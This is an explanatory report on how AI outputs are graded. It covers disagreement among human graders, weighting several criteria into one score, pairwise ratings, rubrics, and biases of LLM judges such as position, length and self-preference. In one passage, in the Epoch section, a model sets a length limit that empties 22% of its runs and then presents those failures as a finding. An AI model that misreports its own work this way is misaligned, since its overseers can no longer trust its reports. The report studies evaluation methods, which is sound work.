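- 124 short pieces of Java code, which nine computer science students graded for readability.

The researchers sorted the items in each dataset by how closely the graders had agreed. A code summary had high consensus if all three grades matched and low consensus if all three differed. A commit message had high consensus if all six grades matched and low consensus if the highest and lowest were at least two points apart. Nine people almost never agree completely, so for readability, consensus was high if at least five of the nine grades matched the median. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each group, with its share of the items in brackets. Where two shares appear, they are for the summaries of Java and Python code.

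| What people graded | All items | High consensus | Partial consensus | Low consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summary: content | 0.75 | 1.00 (51%, 32%) | 0.54 (45%, 56%) | 0.01 (4%, 12%) |
| Code summary: conciseness | 0.52 | 1.00 (64%, 43%) | 0.13 (33%, 51%) | −0.23 (3%, 6%) |
| Code summary: fluency | 0.50 | 1.00 (48%, 30%) | 0.27 (47%, 60%) | −0.21 (5%, 10%) |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.57 | 1.00 (9%) | 0.76 (47%) | 0.24 (45%) |
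| Commit message: why | 0.69 | 1.00 (21%) | 0.83 (29%) | 0.40 (50%) |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.35 (48%) | 0.12 (45%) | −0.02 (7%) |

Alpha has to fall from left to right because the researchers sorted the items by agreement, so the shares are more informative. When the six people rated how well commit messages explain the reason for a change, their scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale for half of the messages, even though the alpha of 0.69 looks fairly good.

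Claims that an LLM judge agrees with people better than people agree with each other can rest on an unfair comparison. On the 200 contested messages for the "why" criterion, GPT-4's grades had an alpha of 0.63 with the median human grade, while the people's grades had an alpha of only 0.40 with one another. A median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than another person's grade.

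He and colleagues therefore gave people the same advantage by comparing each of the six people's grades with the median of the other five. On the contested messages, this human baseline was 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 was no longer statistically significant. When they compared GPT-4 with individual people instead of a median, it kept a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07.

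Even with a fair baseline, the choice of items can favour the judge. Suppose three people give a summary a 1, a 3 and a 5, so the researchers class it as contested. The person who gave it a 1 is three points below the median of the other two scores, and the person who gave it a 5 is three points above. A judge that gives every summary a 3, whatever its quality, matches the overall median exactly. The researchers picked this summary because the three people disagreed, so their average error is bound to be high, while the judge's scores played no part in the selection.

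To measure this effect, the researchers used one of the three people who had graded each code summary as the judge, and classed a summary as contested if the other two disagreed. For content, GPT-4-turbo had originally led the human baseline by 0.43 on contested summaries in both programming languages. The person acting as judge led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, purely because of how the researchers selected the summaries. On summaries selected this way, GPT-4-turbo had a smaller lead of 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

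Commit messages had six graders, so the researchers could use three to pick the contested items and the other three to set the baseline. With this split, GPT-4's lead on the "why" criterion shrank to 0.03.

Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored 0.03 to 0.30 below the held-out-human baseline on every criterion, although the gap for readability wasn't statistically significant. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. They beat GPT-4 at judging how well commit messages described what had changed (alphas of 0.45 to 0.54, against 0.41) but did worse at judging how well the messages described why it had changed (0.60 to 0.64, against 0.75). Two methods that combine grades from several LLM judges matched the human baseline on readability but mostly fell short on the other criteria.

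Disagreement among people can't explain all of this, since the newer judges also fell short on code summaries that all three people had graded identically. But some of their lowest scores are misleading. On commit messages with unanimous "why" grades, the three newer models had alphas between −0.03 and 0.30, partly because the human grades were so unevenly distributed. For the same reason, the shop's two employees had a kappa of 0.11 even though they agreed on 84% of summaries.

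### Disagreement among experts

The graders in these datasets were mostly students and volunteers, and experienced professionals might agree more. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on work such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work.

The researchers had experts in the relevant occupations grade the outputs for 220 of these tasks. Each expert saw the request, any accompanying files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional, and ranked the work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the experts had to justify their choices in detail. Every model did each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model.

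The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, a figure that isn't corrected for chance. If each expert had always picked one of two winners, and picked each half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa, which corrects for it, would be 0.42. This is only a rough guide because experts could also declare a tie, but it suggests that a single expert's verdict is weak evidence about a single piece of work.

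Experts also disagreed in a follow-up, in which researchers asked new experts how bad GPT-5's outputs were when they had lost to a human's work. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. In roughly 3%, the expert called the output catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. Most often, the experts judged the output acceptable but weaker than the human's.

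The experts spent a long time on each comparison, so carelessness probably isn't the main reason they disagreed. They had to choose an overall winner, and the models had different strengths. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Two accountants could notice the same faults in two spreadsheets but disagree about which spreadsheet is better because they weigh neatness and accuracy differently. The experts may also have recognised some of the models. Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, so a few verdicts may reflect opinions about the company that made the model.

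### What better instructions can fix

One could object that all this disagreement is a sign of bad management, and that graders would agree if they had a proper rubric and training.

Some causes of disagreement between graders can be fixed. Training, breaks and a second look reduce careless mistakes. Showing graders the full email helps if they lack context. But if the summary is ambiguous, the support staff will misread it too, so the shop should give it a lower grade instead of explaining it to the graders. A rubric can also define a vague criterion. If it says that "considerate" refers to tone and not length, the employee who was grading for brevity will stop doing so.

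Instructions can also address the forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "Maybe" option and telling graders to use it whenever Yes and No both seem reasonable. In the earlier example, 30% would then say Yes, 30% No and 40% Maybe. The graders would be as undecided as before, but their doubt would be recorded, and the results would no longer depend on how undecided people break ties.

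Principled differences are harder to remove. The shop could rule that a reply is considerate if it apologises and says what happens next. Its graders would soon agree almost perfectly, which would raise kappa. But "Sorry. We have sent a replacement. You will not receive a refund" would pass, and it is hardly warmer than the original. The employee who thinks the refusal is disrespectful still thinks so, but no longer grades replies on that basis. The rule may be a sensible way to settle the disagreement, but the higher kappa is no evidence that it is correct.

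Guerdan and colleagues think that more context and more specific rubrics can reduce indeterminacy but will rarely eliminate it for properties such as helpfulness and relevance. So it makes sense to improve the instructions first, then treat any remaining disagreement as information about the outputs.

### What can replace a gold label

The simplest alternative is to keep all the grades. "Six out of ten employees found this reply considerate" contains more information than "considerate", and the shop can still base decisions on it. The shop might hold back any reply that at least half of its graders could reasonably call inconsiderate. In the earlier example, 70% of graders accept No, so the shop would hold the reply back whichever answer the undecided graders would have picked if forced to choose. The cutoff is a policy decision that depends on how much an offended customer would cost the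 shop. Keeping the distribution takes more graders, since three people can't distinguish a reply that 55% would accept from one that 75% would.

An LLM judge can also be compared with the distribution of people's grades instead of a gold label. He and colleagues propose a score that measures how far a judge's grades are from each person's grade. A judge scores 0 if it picks grades at random and 1 if its grades are as close to people's grades as those are to each other. Items on which people agree count for more. If three people give a summary a 1, a 3 and a 5, it may not count at all, because random grades would be closer to those three grades than the three are to one another. The contested half of the commit messages gets only 17% of the weight on the "why" criterion. This weighting ranks judges more fairly, but it makes a high score very weak evidence of how a judge handles contested outputs.

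Evaluators also need to specify whose grades a distribution describes. Six out of ten of the shop's employees may find the reply considerate, but its customers are the ones who receive it. Guerdan and colleagues treat graders as a sample from a defined group, such as a product's users in one region or licensed radiologists. If most of a sample of customers found the reply considerate, the shop could claim that most of its customers do, and someone else could check that claim with another sample. The shop would still have to decide whether to count wholesale buyers and first-time customers together, since 60% could mean that nearly all of one group like the reply and nearly all of the other dislike it.

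When the shop can't survey anyone, it can make one person responsible for the decision. The head of customer service might rule that replies must never mention a refund that the customer didn't ask for. The graders then have a correct answer again, because their job is to apply the shop's policy, and kappa becomes a reasonable measure of how well they do it. The head of customer service should also grade some replies twice, a few weeks apart, to check that the standard stays consistent. To save that person's time, three employees could grade each reply first and pass on only the ones they disagree about. This fits the advice of He and colleagues to have people review contested outputs even where an LLM judge handles the rest.

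## What is lost when several criteria become one number?

Even if the shop's graders agree on what "accurate" and "considerate" mean, the shop still has to turn several grades into one decision, because it can install only one system.

Suppose systems X and Y each draft a reply to the customer with the cracked lid. X gets every fact right but is a little brusque and doesn't explain how to return the broken item. Y answers all the customer's questions warmly but gives the wrong delivery date. The graders give X 5 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 3 for tone. They give Y 3, 5 and 4. On a plain average, Y wins by 4.0 to 3.67. With the same grades, X wins by 4.2 to 3.6 if the shop gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and the other two criteria 0.2 each.

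### Weights and minimum grades

Both results come from the same formula, in which the weights add up to 1:

overall score = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × tone

The weights are a value judgement, because they set how much of one quality the shop will give up for another. With equal weights, one extra point for tone makes up for one lost point of accuracy. With weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 each for completeness and tone, it takes three extra points. If completeness and tone share the remaining weight equally, X wins whenever accuracy gets more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the total. Grading more replies won't show whether accuracy should get 40% or 50%.

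Even equal weights can favor one criterion, depending on how the criteria are divided. If the shop splits tone into politeness and warmth, tone makes up half of the plain average and accuracy drops from a third to a quarter. A criterion also has more influence when its grades vary more. If nearly every reply gets a 4 or 5 for accuracy while the grades for tone run from 1 to 5, differences in tone will determine most comparisons.

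A more serious problem is that good grades on some criteria can offset a terrible grade on another. For example, a third reply might be charming and thorough but tell a customer who asked for a replacement that a refund is on its way.

| Reply | Accuracy | Completeness | Tone | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.67 | 4.2 |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.6 |
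| Charming but false | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.67 | 2.6 |

With equal weights, the false reply ties with X. Giving accuracy more weight makes the false reply lose here, but a false reply would just need higher scores on the other criteria to make up for it. If the shop instead rejects every reply that scores below 4 for accuracy and averages the scores of only the rest, charm can't make up for a false statement.

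Thresholds have drawbacks too. Y now fails along with the false reply, although a wrong date is a much smaller mistake than a reversed request. A minor disagreement over whether a reply deserves a 3 or a 4 can also decide whether it passes. And the shop has to apply the minimum to each reply, because a system can pass on average and still make awful mistakes. For example, seven replies that score 5 for accuracy and one that scores 1 average 4.5.

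An overall score can also hide an improvement. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, studied models that turn a written description of a process, such as uploading a document, into code for a diagram. Two LLM judges graded the diagrams on criteria including syntax, logic and completeness, all weighted equally in the overall score. Changes to the prompt raised the logic score from 67.71 to 80.58 for one small model, Llama 3.1-8B, and from 58.90 to 73.90 for another, Granite 3.3-8B, but the overall score fell. Zhou and Shbita suspect that the diagrams became more logical but less complete, though they don't give the completeness scores. A developer who watched only the overall score would have discarded the new prompt without learning that it had improved the logic.

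### Pairwise votes and ratings

The shop could avoid setting weights by asking graders which reply is better overall. But each grader then weighs accuracy against tone privately. If ten graders vote for Y and six for X, the shop can't tell whether the ten forgave the wrong delivery date or failed to notice it.

To rank many systems from such votes, leaderboards often use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a single rating and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two ratings:

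probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(rating of A − rating of B))

Two systems with the same rating each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A beat B on 63 out of 100 emails, the best-fitting gap between their ratings is ln(63/37) = 0.53. Many leaderboards rescale the ratings as chess does, so that a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one. The gap between A and B is then about 92 points.

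The model also makes predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. If B beats C on 63 out of 100 emails as well, A's rating is 1.06 above C's, and A should beat C on about 74. This is convenient, but it requires all the systems to lie on one line from worse to better. With several criteria, they may not. Suppose graders rank three systems like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
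| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
| Completeness | Y | Z | X |
| Tone | Z | X | Y |

A grader might compare three systems, X, Y and Z, on accuracy, completeness and tone. X beats Y on accuracy and tone, Y beats Z on accuracy and completeness, and Z beats X on completeness and tone. If the grader prefers whichever system wins on more criteria, they will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and no ranking can match all three choices. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in elections in 1785.

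Now suppose that a third of the graders care only about accuracy, a third only about completeness and a third only about tone. X gets two thirds of the votes against Y, Y gets two thirds against Z, and Z gets two thirds against X. If all pairs meet equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives the three systems identical ratings and wrongly predicts an even split for every pair. If X and Y meet ten times as often as the other pairs, X comes top because it mostly faces the rival it beats. If Y and Z meet ten times as often, Y comes top, even though the graders' opinions are the same.

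A system that is best on every criterion can't be part of a cycle like this. Cycles are more plausible among systems that are close overall but have different strengths, as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 did in OpenAI's GDPval test. Anyone who relies on a single rating assumes that such differences don't matter much. They also assume that the voters and their requests resemble the people and tasks the system will serve, so a rating based on programmers' votes is of little use to a shop that wants help with its emails.

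### Rubrics with many yes-or-no questions

An evaluator can ask many narrow questions instead of asking for a few broad grades. The best-known example in medicine is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which grades answers in 5,000 health conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion belongs to one of five groups, which include accuracy, completeness and communication.

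In HealthBench, each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned. The grader is usually a language model, GPT-4.1 (BiopharmaTrend, *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios*).

The shop could write a similar rubric for summaries of the cracked-lid email:

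- Says that the customer wants a replacement: +5
- Says that the lid was cracked: +3
- Says that the customer doesn't want a refund: +2
- Says that the customer wants a refund: −8

Summary A, which was clumsy but correct, gets all 10 points. Summary B, which reversed the request, gets 3 − 8 = −5. The summary "The lid was cracked" gets 3.

Keeping the criteria separate mainly helps the shop diagnose failures. It can see what went wrong from a list of failed questions, but not from a grade of 2 out of 5. If 40 of a system's 100 emails fail the refund question, the shop can add a line about refunds to its prompt template and check whether fewer emails fail.

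Narrow questions should also make grading more repeatable, since they leave less to interpret. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), researchers built automated checks for single requirements, using either scripts or instructions to a language model. A person reviewed 1,095 results and agreed with 95.6% of them. The researchers sampled equal numbers of passes and failures for each requirement where possible, so the checks couldn't have reached that figure by passing nearly everything, but it reflects only one reviewer's judgment.

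The score still depends on value judgements. Someone decided to deduct 8 points for reversing the request and 2 for omitting the refund. The number of questions also acts as a weight. If a physician writes six questions about completeness and two about communication, all worth the same, completeness counts three times as much. Such a rubric may also favour long answers, which have more chances to mention something on the list. HealthBench includes a smaller version that uses 34 criteria checked by several physicians, such as referring an emergency to proper care. This makes the choice of criteria less dependent on individual taste, but someone still has to set the weights.

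A test can give perfectly repeatable results and still be nearly useless if its questions are badly chosen. Zhou and Shbita's other case study covers tests of whether models follow complicated instructions. One of these tests, IFEval, includes a request for a story that uses the letter "i" no more than twice. The grading script counts the letter but doesn't check whether the output is a story, so a model could pass by printing a single "a". Zhou and Shbita scored a fake model that answered every request with the same meaningless string of letters. It got 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, a very early language model.

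Questions about content can fix that fault, but they don't always show why a model failed. In an example from ComplexBench, another test in the case study, the model must discuss ancient Chinese classics at length but answer questions about other books with "I am still learning about this question." A user then asks about four famous Chinese novels. The rubric has six yes-or-no questions, five of which apply only if the model recognises the novels as classics. Zhou and Shbita point out that if the model gives the stock reply, the rubric can't show whether it didn't know the novels or ignored the instruction.

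### Criteria that change during grading

Writing a good rubric in advance is difficult because people often find out what they want by reading outputs. Suppose a shop's head of customer service has graded 20 replies on accuracy, completeness and tone, and the next reply promises delivery by Friday. The shop can't guarantee that, so the reply looks unacceptable, but nobody had thought to write a rule against such promises. Some of the first 20 replies may contain similar ones.

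Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this problem criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched developers use a tool that helps people write criteria and grade a model's outputs. The developers needed criteria to start grading, but they changed them as they graded. The researchers compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme after seeing students' mistakes. The researchers couldn't tell whether the criteria would have settled with another hour or two of grading.

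Drift makes scores hard to compare, because graders may apply a different standard in the afternoon than they did in the morning. It can also favour one system. If the shop develops its rubric by reading only X's replies, the rubric will cover X's typical faults and may miss Y's. A new model can make mistakes nobody has seen before, so even a settled rubric may need to change again.

A sensible response is to revise the criteria on a trial set and then freeze them. The shop could read 30 replies from both systems with the names hidden, revise the rubric until nothing new turns up, and then grade a fresh set with the final version. *What Prompts Don't Say* later used a similar procedure, refining each automated check on a separate set of examples until its results matched human judgments well. If a serious new fault appears in the fresh set, the shop should add it to the rubric and regrade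 every reply from both systems.

### Good averages and rare disasters

Averaging over test cases has the same problem as averaging over criteria, because many good outputs can offset a disastrous one. Suppose one system gets nine summaries out of ten completely right on the shop's rubric of points and reverses the request in the tenth, as Summary B did. Its average is (9 × 1.0 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.85. Another system always leaves out that the customer doesn't want a refund but gets everything else right, so its average is 0.80. The first system scores higher, even though it would mislead the support staff about one customer in ten.

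The computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues in *Challenges in Evaluating LLMs* that language models usually write very good texts but occasionally produce garbage, and that most evaluations report only average quality. He thinks researchers pay too little attention to this problem. On HealthBench, the best models doubled the average score within a year, but according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), performance dropped by a third in the worst case. Each patient receives one answer, which can be bad even when the average is good.

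An evaluator can report the share of outputs that fall below an acceptable standard along with the average, though estimating how often a rare failure occurs takes many test cases. The Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work such as architecture and video editing, uses a similar share as its main measure. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one that a paid professional made, and the index is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Excellent work on one project therefore can't make up for poor work on another, but work that falls just short counts the same as an empty file. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, compared with 2.5% for the best model at the test's release.

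### Correct but inappropriate

A quality that nobody grades has a weight of zero, however poor the output is in that respect. Reiter gives the example of Med-PaLM, a medical model, which was explaining the causes of ear pain. It listed infections and earwax, then added that ear pain can also be a sign of a brain tumour or a stroke. A doctor objected to the last part because it would frighten patients, not because it was false. The doctor would instead have told them to come back if the pain persisted or got worse.

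That sentence could gain points on one criterion of a rubric, "Mentions serious possible causes", and lose points on another, "Avoids alarming the patient without good reason". It would pass a check of factual accuracy alone.

Reiter also describes a study in which researchers collected people's struggles with their diet and had ChatGPT respond. One person wrote about eating unhealthy food for comfort when stressed. ChatGPT suggested making a conscious effort to choose healthier food from the next day. Experts thought this was unhelpful and could make the person feel worse. They judged 15% of all the responses inappropriate or unsafe, but factual errors were rare, so an accuracy score would not show most of these problems. The models are old and newer ones may well be more tactful, but an accuracy score would not show that improvement either.

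### Index scores and real work

In autumn 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October version in *The Epoch Brief*. It had eleven tasks in five areas, including graphic design, research planning and short reports. Each of six models got its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt per task, with no human help.

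In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the rubrics covered the standards that Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because models may have met the easier items and missed the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight length limit on the tested models' answers that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues write that if a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

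The November version included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that these two top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, and that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on it. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including these two, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, so a record on the index did not indicate that a model could take over an employee's work.

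Epoch's results shouldn't count as a general verdict on these models, since one organisation's tasks are a narrow sample. Another test, GDPx from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. Choosing fields is a way of setting weights, and GDPx's makers at least explain their choice. They picked the fields where they expect the best models to matter most and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as bad at software engineering.

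Epoch has shown that its own index can hide the same kind of weakness. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index but trailed by 164 to 167 on a version limited to software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A software company choosing by overall score would have picked the weaker model for its purpose.

### When one number is enough

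If one system is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on some, any reasonable set of weights ranks it higher, so averaging does no harm. The shop can check for something close to this by trying several sets of weights its staff would defend. If X wins under all of them, the staff don't need to agree on exact weights. X and Y fail this check because the winner changes when accuracy's weight passes 43%.

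A single number is also fine as a warning sign. A shop that reruns the same test cases after every update can watch the overall score and check the separate criteria when the score falls. The shop should still check them occasionally when the score is steady, because better tone could offset worse accuracy.

A single number is easiest to justify when the criteria share a common unit. Suppose a wrong delivery date costs the shop £12 on average in refunds and staff time, a missing instruction costs £3 because the customer writes again, and a brusque reply costs £1 in lost business. The shop can then add up the expected cost per email and choose the cheaper system. It makes sense to count four missing instructions as much as one wrong date because they cost the same. The estimates may be rough, but people can dispute and improve them, which is harder with a weight of 0.2. A reply that ignores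 a customer's injury doesn't belong in that sum, so the shop should set a separate minimum standard for it.

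## How far can a language model replace the human grader?

Whatever criteria the shop chooses, someone has to apply them to every reply. Its staff could grade a hundred replies, but they could hardly grade a thousand a day. An LLM judge could grade them all. How far the shop can rely on those grades depends on what it uses them for.

### From prompt to grade

A judge works only from its prompt, so the prompt has to contain everything that matters for the grade. A typical prompt, from *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025), contains the instruction given to the tested model, the model's response, a reference answer that deserves a 5, and a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5. It also instructs the judge to write feedback and then a whole-number score, which a script extracts.

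With the full prompt, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with human scores. The correlation fell to 0.64 without the reference answer, 0.59 without the rubric and 0.49 without either. For a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 0.64 to 0.35 without either. A rubric that described only the lowest and highest scores worked at least as well as one that described all five. The written feedback made almost no difference when the judge had both a rubric and a reference answer.

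The shop can ask the judge to score replies one at a time or to compare two. Single scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models separately score two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, without a reference answer. GPT-4 had already picked the better response in each pair. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B scored GPT-4's choice higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in about 42%. Another model, InternLM2.5 20B, tied 69% of pairs. A scale from 1 to 10 cut Llama's ties to 27%, but the share of pairs in which it scored the other response higher rose from 7% to 12%. GPT-4's choices aren't always right, but a judge that gives both responses the same score in two fifths of pairs is of limited use for choosing between similar systems.

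One remedy uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to each grade before it picks one:

weighted score = 1 × probability of "1" + 2 × probability of "2" + … + 5 × probability of "5"

If a judge assigns a probability of 0.10 to a 3, 0.55 to a 4 and 0.35 to a 5, the weighted score is 4.25. Another reply might get 3.9, although the judge would most often print a 4 for both. Girrbach and colleagues found that weighted scores identified the better of two responses up to five percentage points more often than ordinary scores from 1 to 10. But many commercial providers don't reveal these probabilities, so the shop may have to show the judge both replies together.

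### Position, length and authorship

When a language model compares two replies, one has to come first in the prompt. The model may show position bias, a tendency to favour a reply because of its place. To guard against this, evaluators usually ask twice, swapping the order the second time. If reply X wins in both orders, they count a win for X. If the reply shown first wins both times, they count a tie.

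*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) showed three early judges pairs of similar answers in both orders, and only GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in more than 60% of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 newer judges on about 541,000 judgements. It used MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations for which people have also picked the better answer, and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for a small model, Qwen 3 8B.

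If Qwen decides some pairs purely by position and the rest on merit, 19.2 points means that it decides about 38% of pairs by position. When Qwen judges a pair in both orders, a decision on merit gives each position one win, while a decision by position gives the same position both wins. Swapping the order turns the pairs decided by position into ties, which makes the win rate fair but leaves the shop with no verdict on more than a third of its replies.

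The order of the two answers affects a model's verdict more when the choice is harder. JudgeBench consists of 350 pairs of answers to questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Norman and colleagues found that the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs when the answers were swapped. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, changing their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

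Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer outputs whatever their quality. When the 2023 study padded 23 answers with repetitive lists, all the judges sometimes preferred the padded version, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the others. This bias may have shrunk, since Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.01 across the 21 judges) between an answer's extra length and its chance of winning. But they used a single set of instructions and didn't alter the answers, so padding a given answer might still help it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) altered answers to test for 12 biases, including one for length, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. The shop can check its own judge by padding a few dozen replies and seeing whether their grades rise.

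Self-preference bias is a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs. It is hard to measure because those outputs may really be better. A judge may also favour its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when grading. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own inferior answers with how often it favours equally inferior answers from a model of similar ability. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one on 40 of 100 questions, and the other model's wrong answer to a correct one on 37. Only three percentage points are then due to self-preference, and the rest are due to poor judging.

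In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no right answer to keep differences in quality from affecting the scores. Self-preference disappeared when they hid who had produced each output. When they added labels, judges gave higher scores to outputs labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as somebody else's, even if the labels were false. So the shop should remove model names from the judge's prompt. This may not be enough if the judge comes from the same company as one of the systems, since other studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favour models from their own family. A judge from a third company is a sensible precaution.

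### Stable grades and correct grades

The same judge can give the same response a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge score every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most probable next token, and higher temperatures make it pick less probable tokens more often. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70 to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40 to 50% of the time.

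Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three language-model judges three times each and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each agreed with itself. When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the conversations.

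Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make the grades more accurate. The table shows how well the judges' labels for the summaries matched human labels. Each figure is the average of a judge's accuracy on the consistent summaries and its accuracy on the inconsistent ones, in percent.

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
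| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance, but the losses are no bigger than the usual variation between runs. The gain from a majority vote is more convincing. Yamauchi and colleagues similarly found that, with scores from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.64 with sampling off and 0.67 when they averaged five sampled scores. Unlike a single score, an average can show that a judge's scores vary between 4 and 5.

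A judge can also be very stable and badly wrong. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of the judges in *Reliability without Validity*, but it also had the highest score for agreement with itself, 0.992 out of 1, because it kept repeating the same biased choices. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92%. Nine people also scored the answers. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, but the models' scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human average. Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average.

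Another way to test a judge is to change an output and see whether the grade changes when it should. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, did this with four judges and four sets of tasks. Some edits, such as paraphrasing a text or adding blank lines and extra spaces, should not have changed the grade. Others reversed the correct grade. No judge was reliable on all four sets. The researchers tried layout changes on three of the sets, and on two of them these changes made the judges less reliable than any other edit did, which is worrying because layout has nothing to do with quality. On the fourth set, they edited records of AI agents at work so that the agents broke the rules in the rubric, and Claude Opus 4.5, one of the judges, caught only 11 of 16 violations.

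These samples are small. Three of the sets had ten texts each, so a single text could move a result by ten percentage points. The test was also strict on student essays. The judges graded them from 1 to 6, and only the exact score counted as correct, though the judges' average error was less than half a point.

### How well judges agree with people

Percent agreement makes a language model judge sound better than it is. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* agreed with people on 79 to 85% of the pairs, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which kappa corrects for, but that can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70. Part of the gap probably comes from judges picking a winner where people saw a tie, since the percentages leave out those pairs and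 the kappas apparently include them.

A low kappa doesn't always mean the judge is poor, because people disagree about these conversations too. In a subset of MT-Bench where at least two people judged each conversation, Haldar and Hockenmaier found an alpha of 0.48 among the people and 0.43 between people and Qwen 3.

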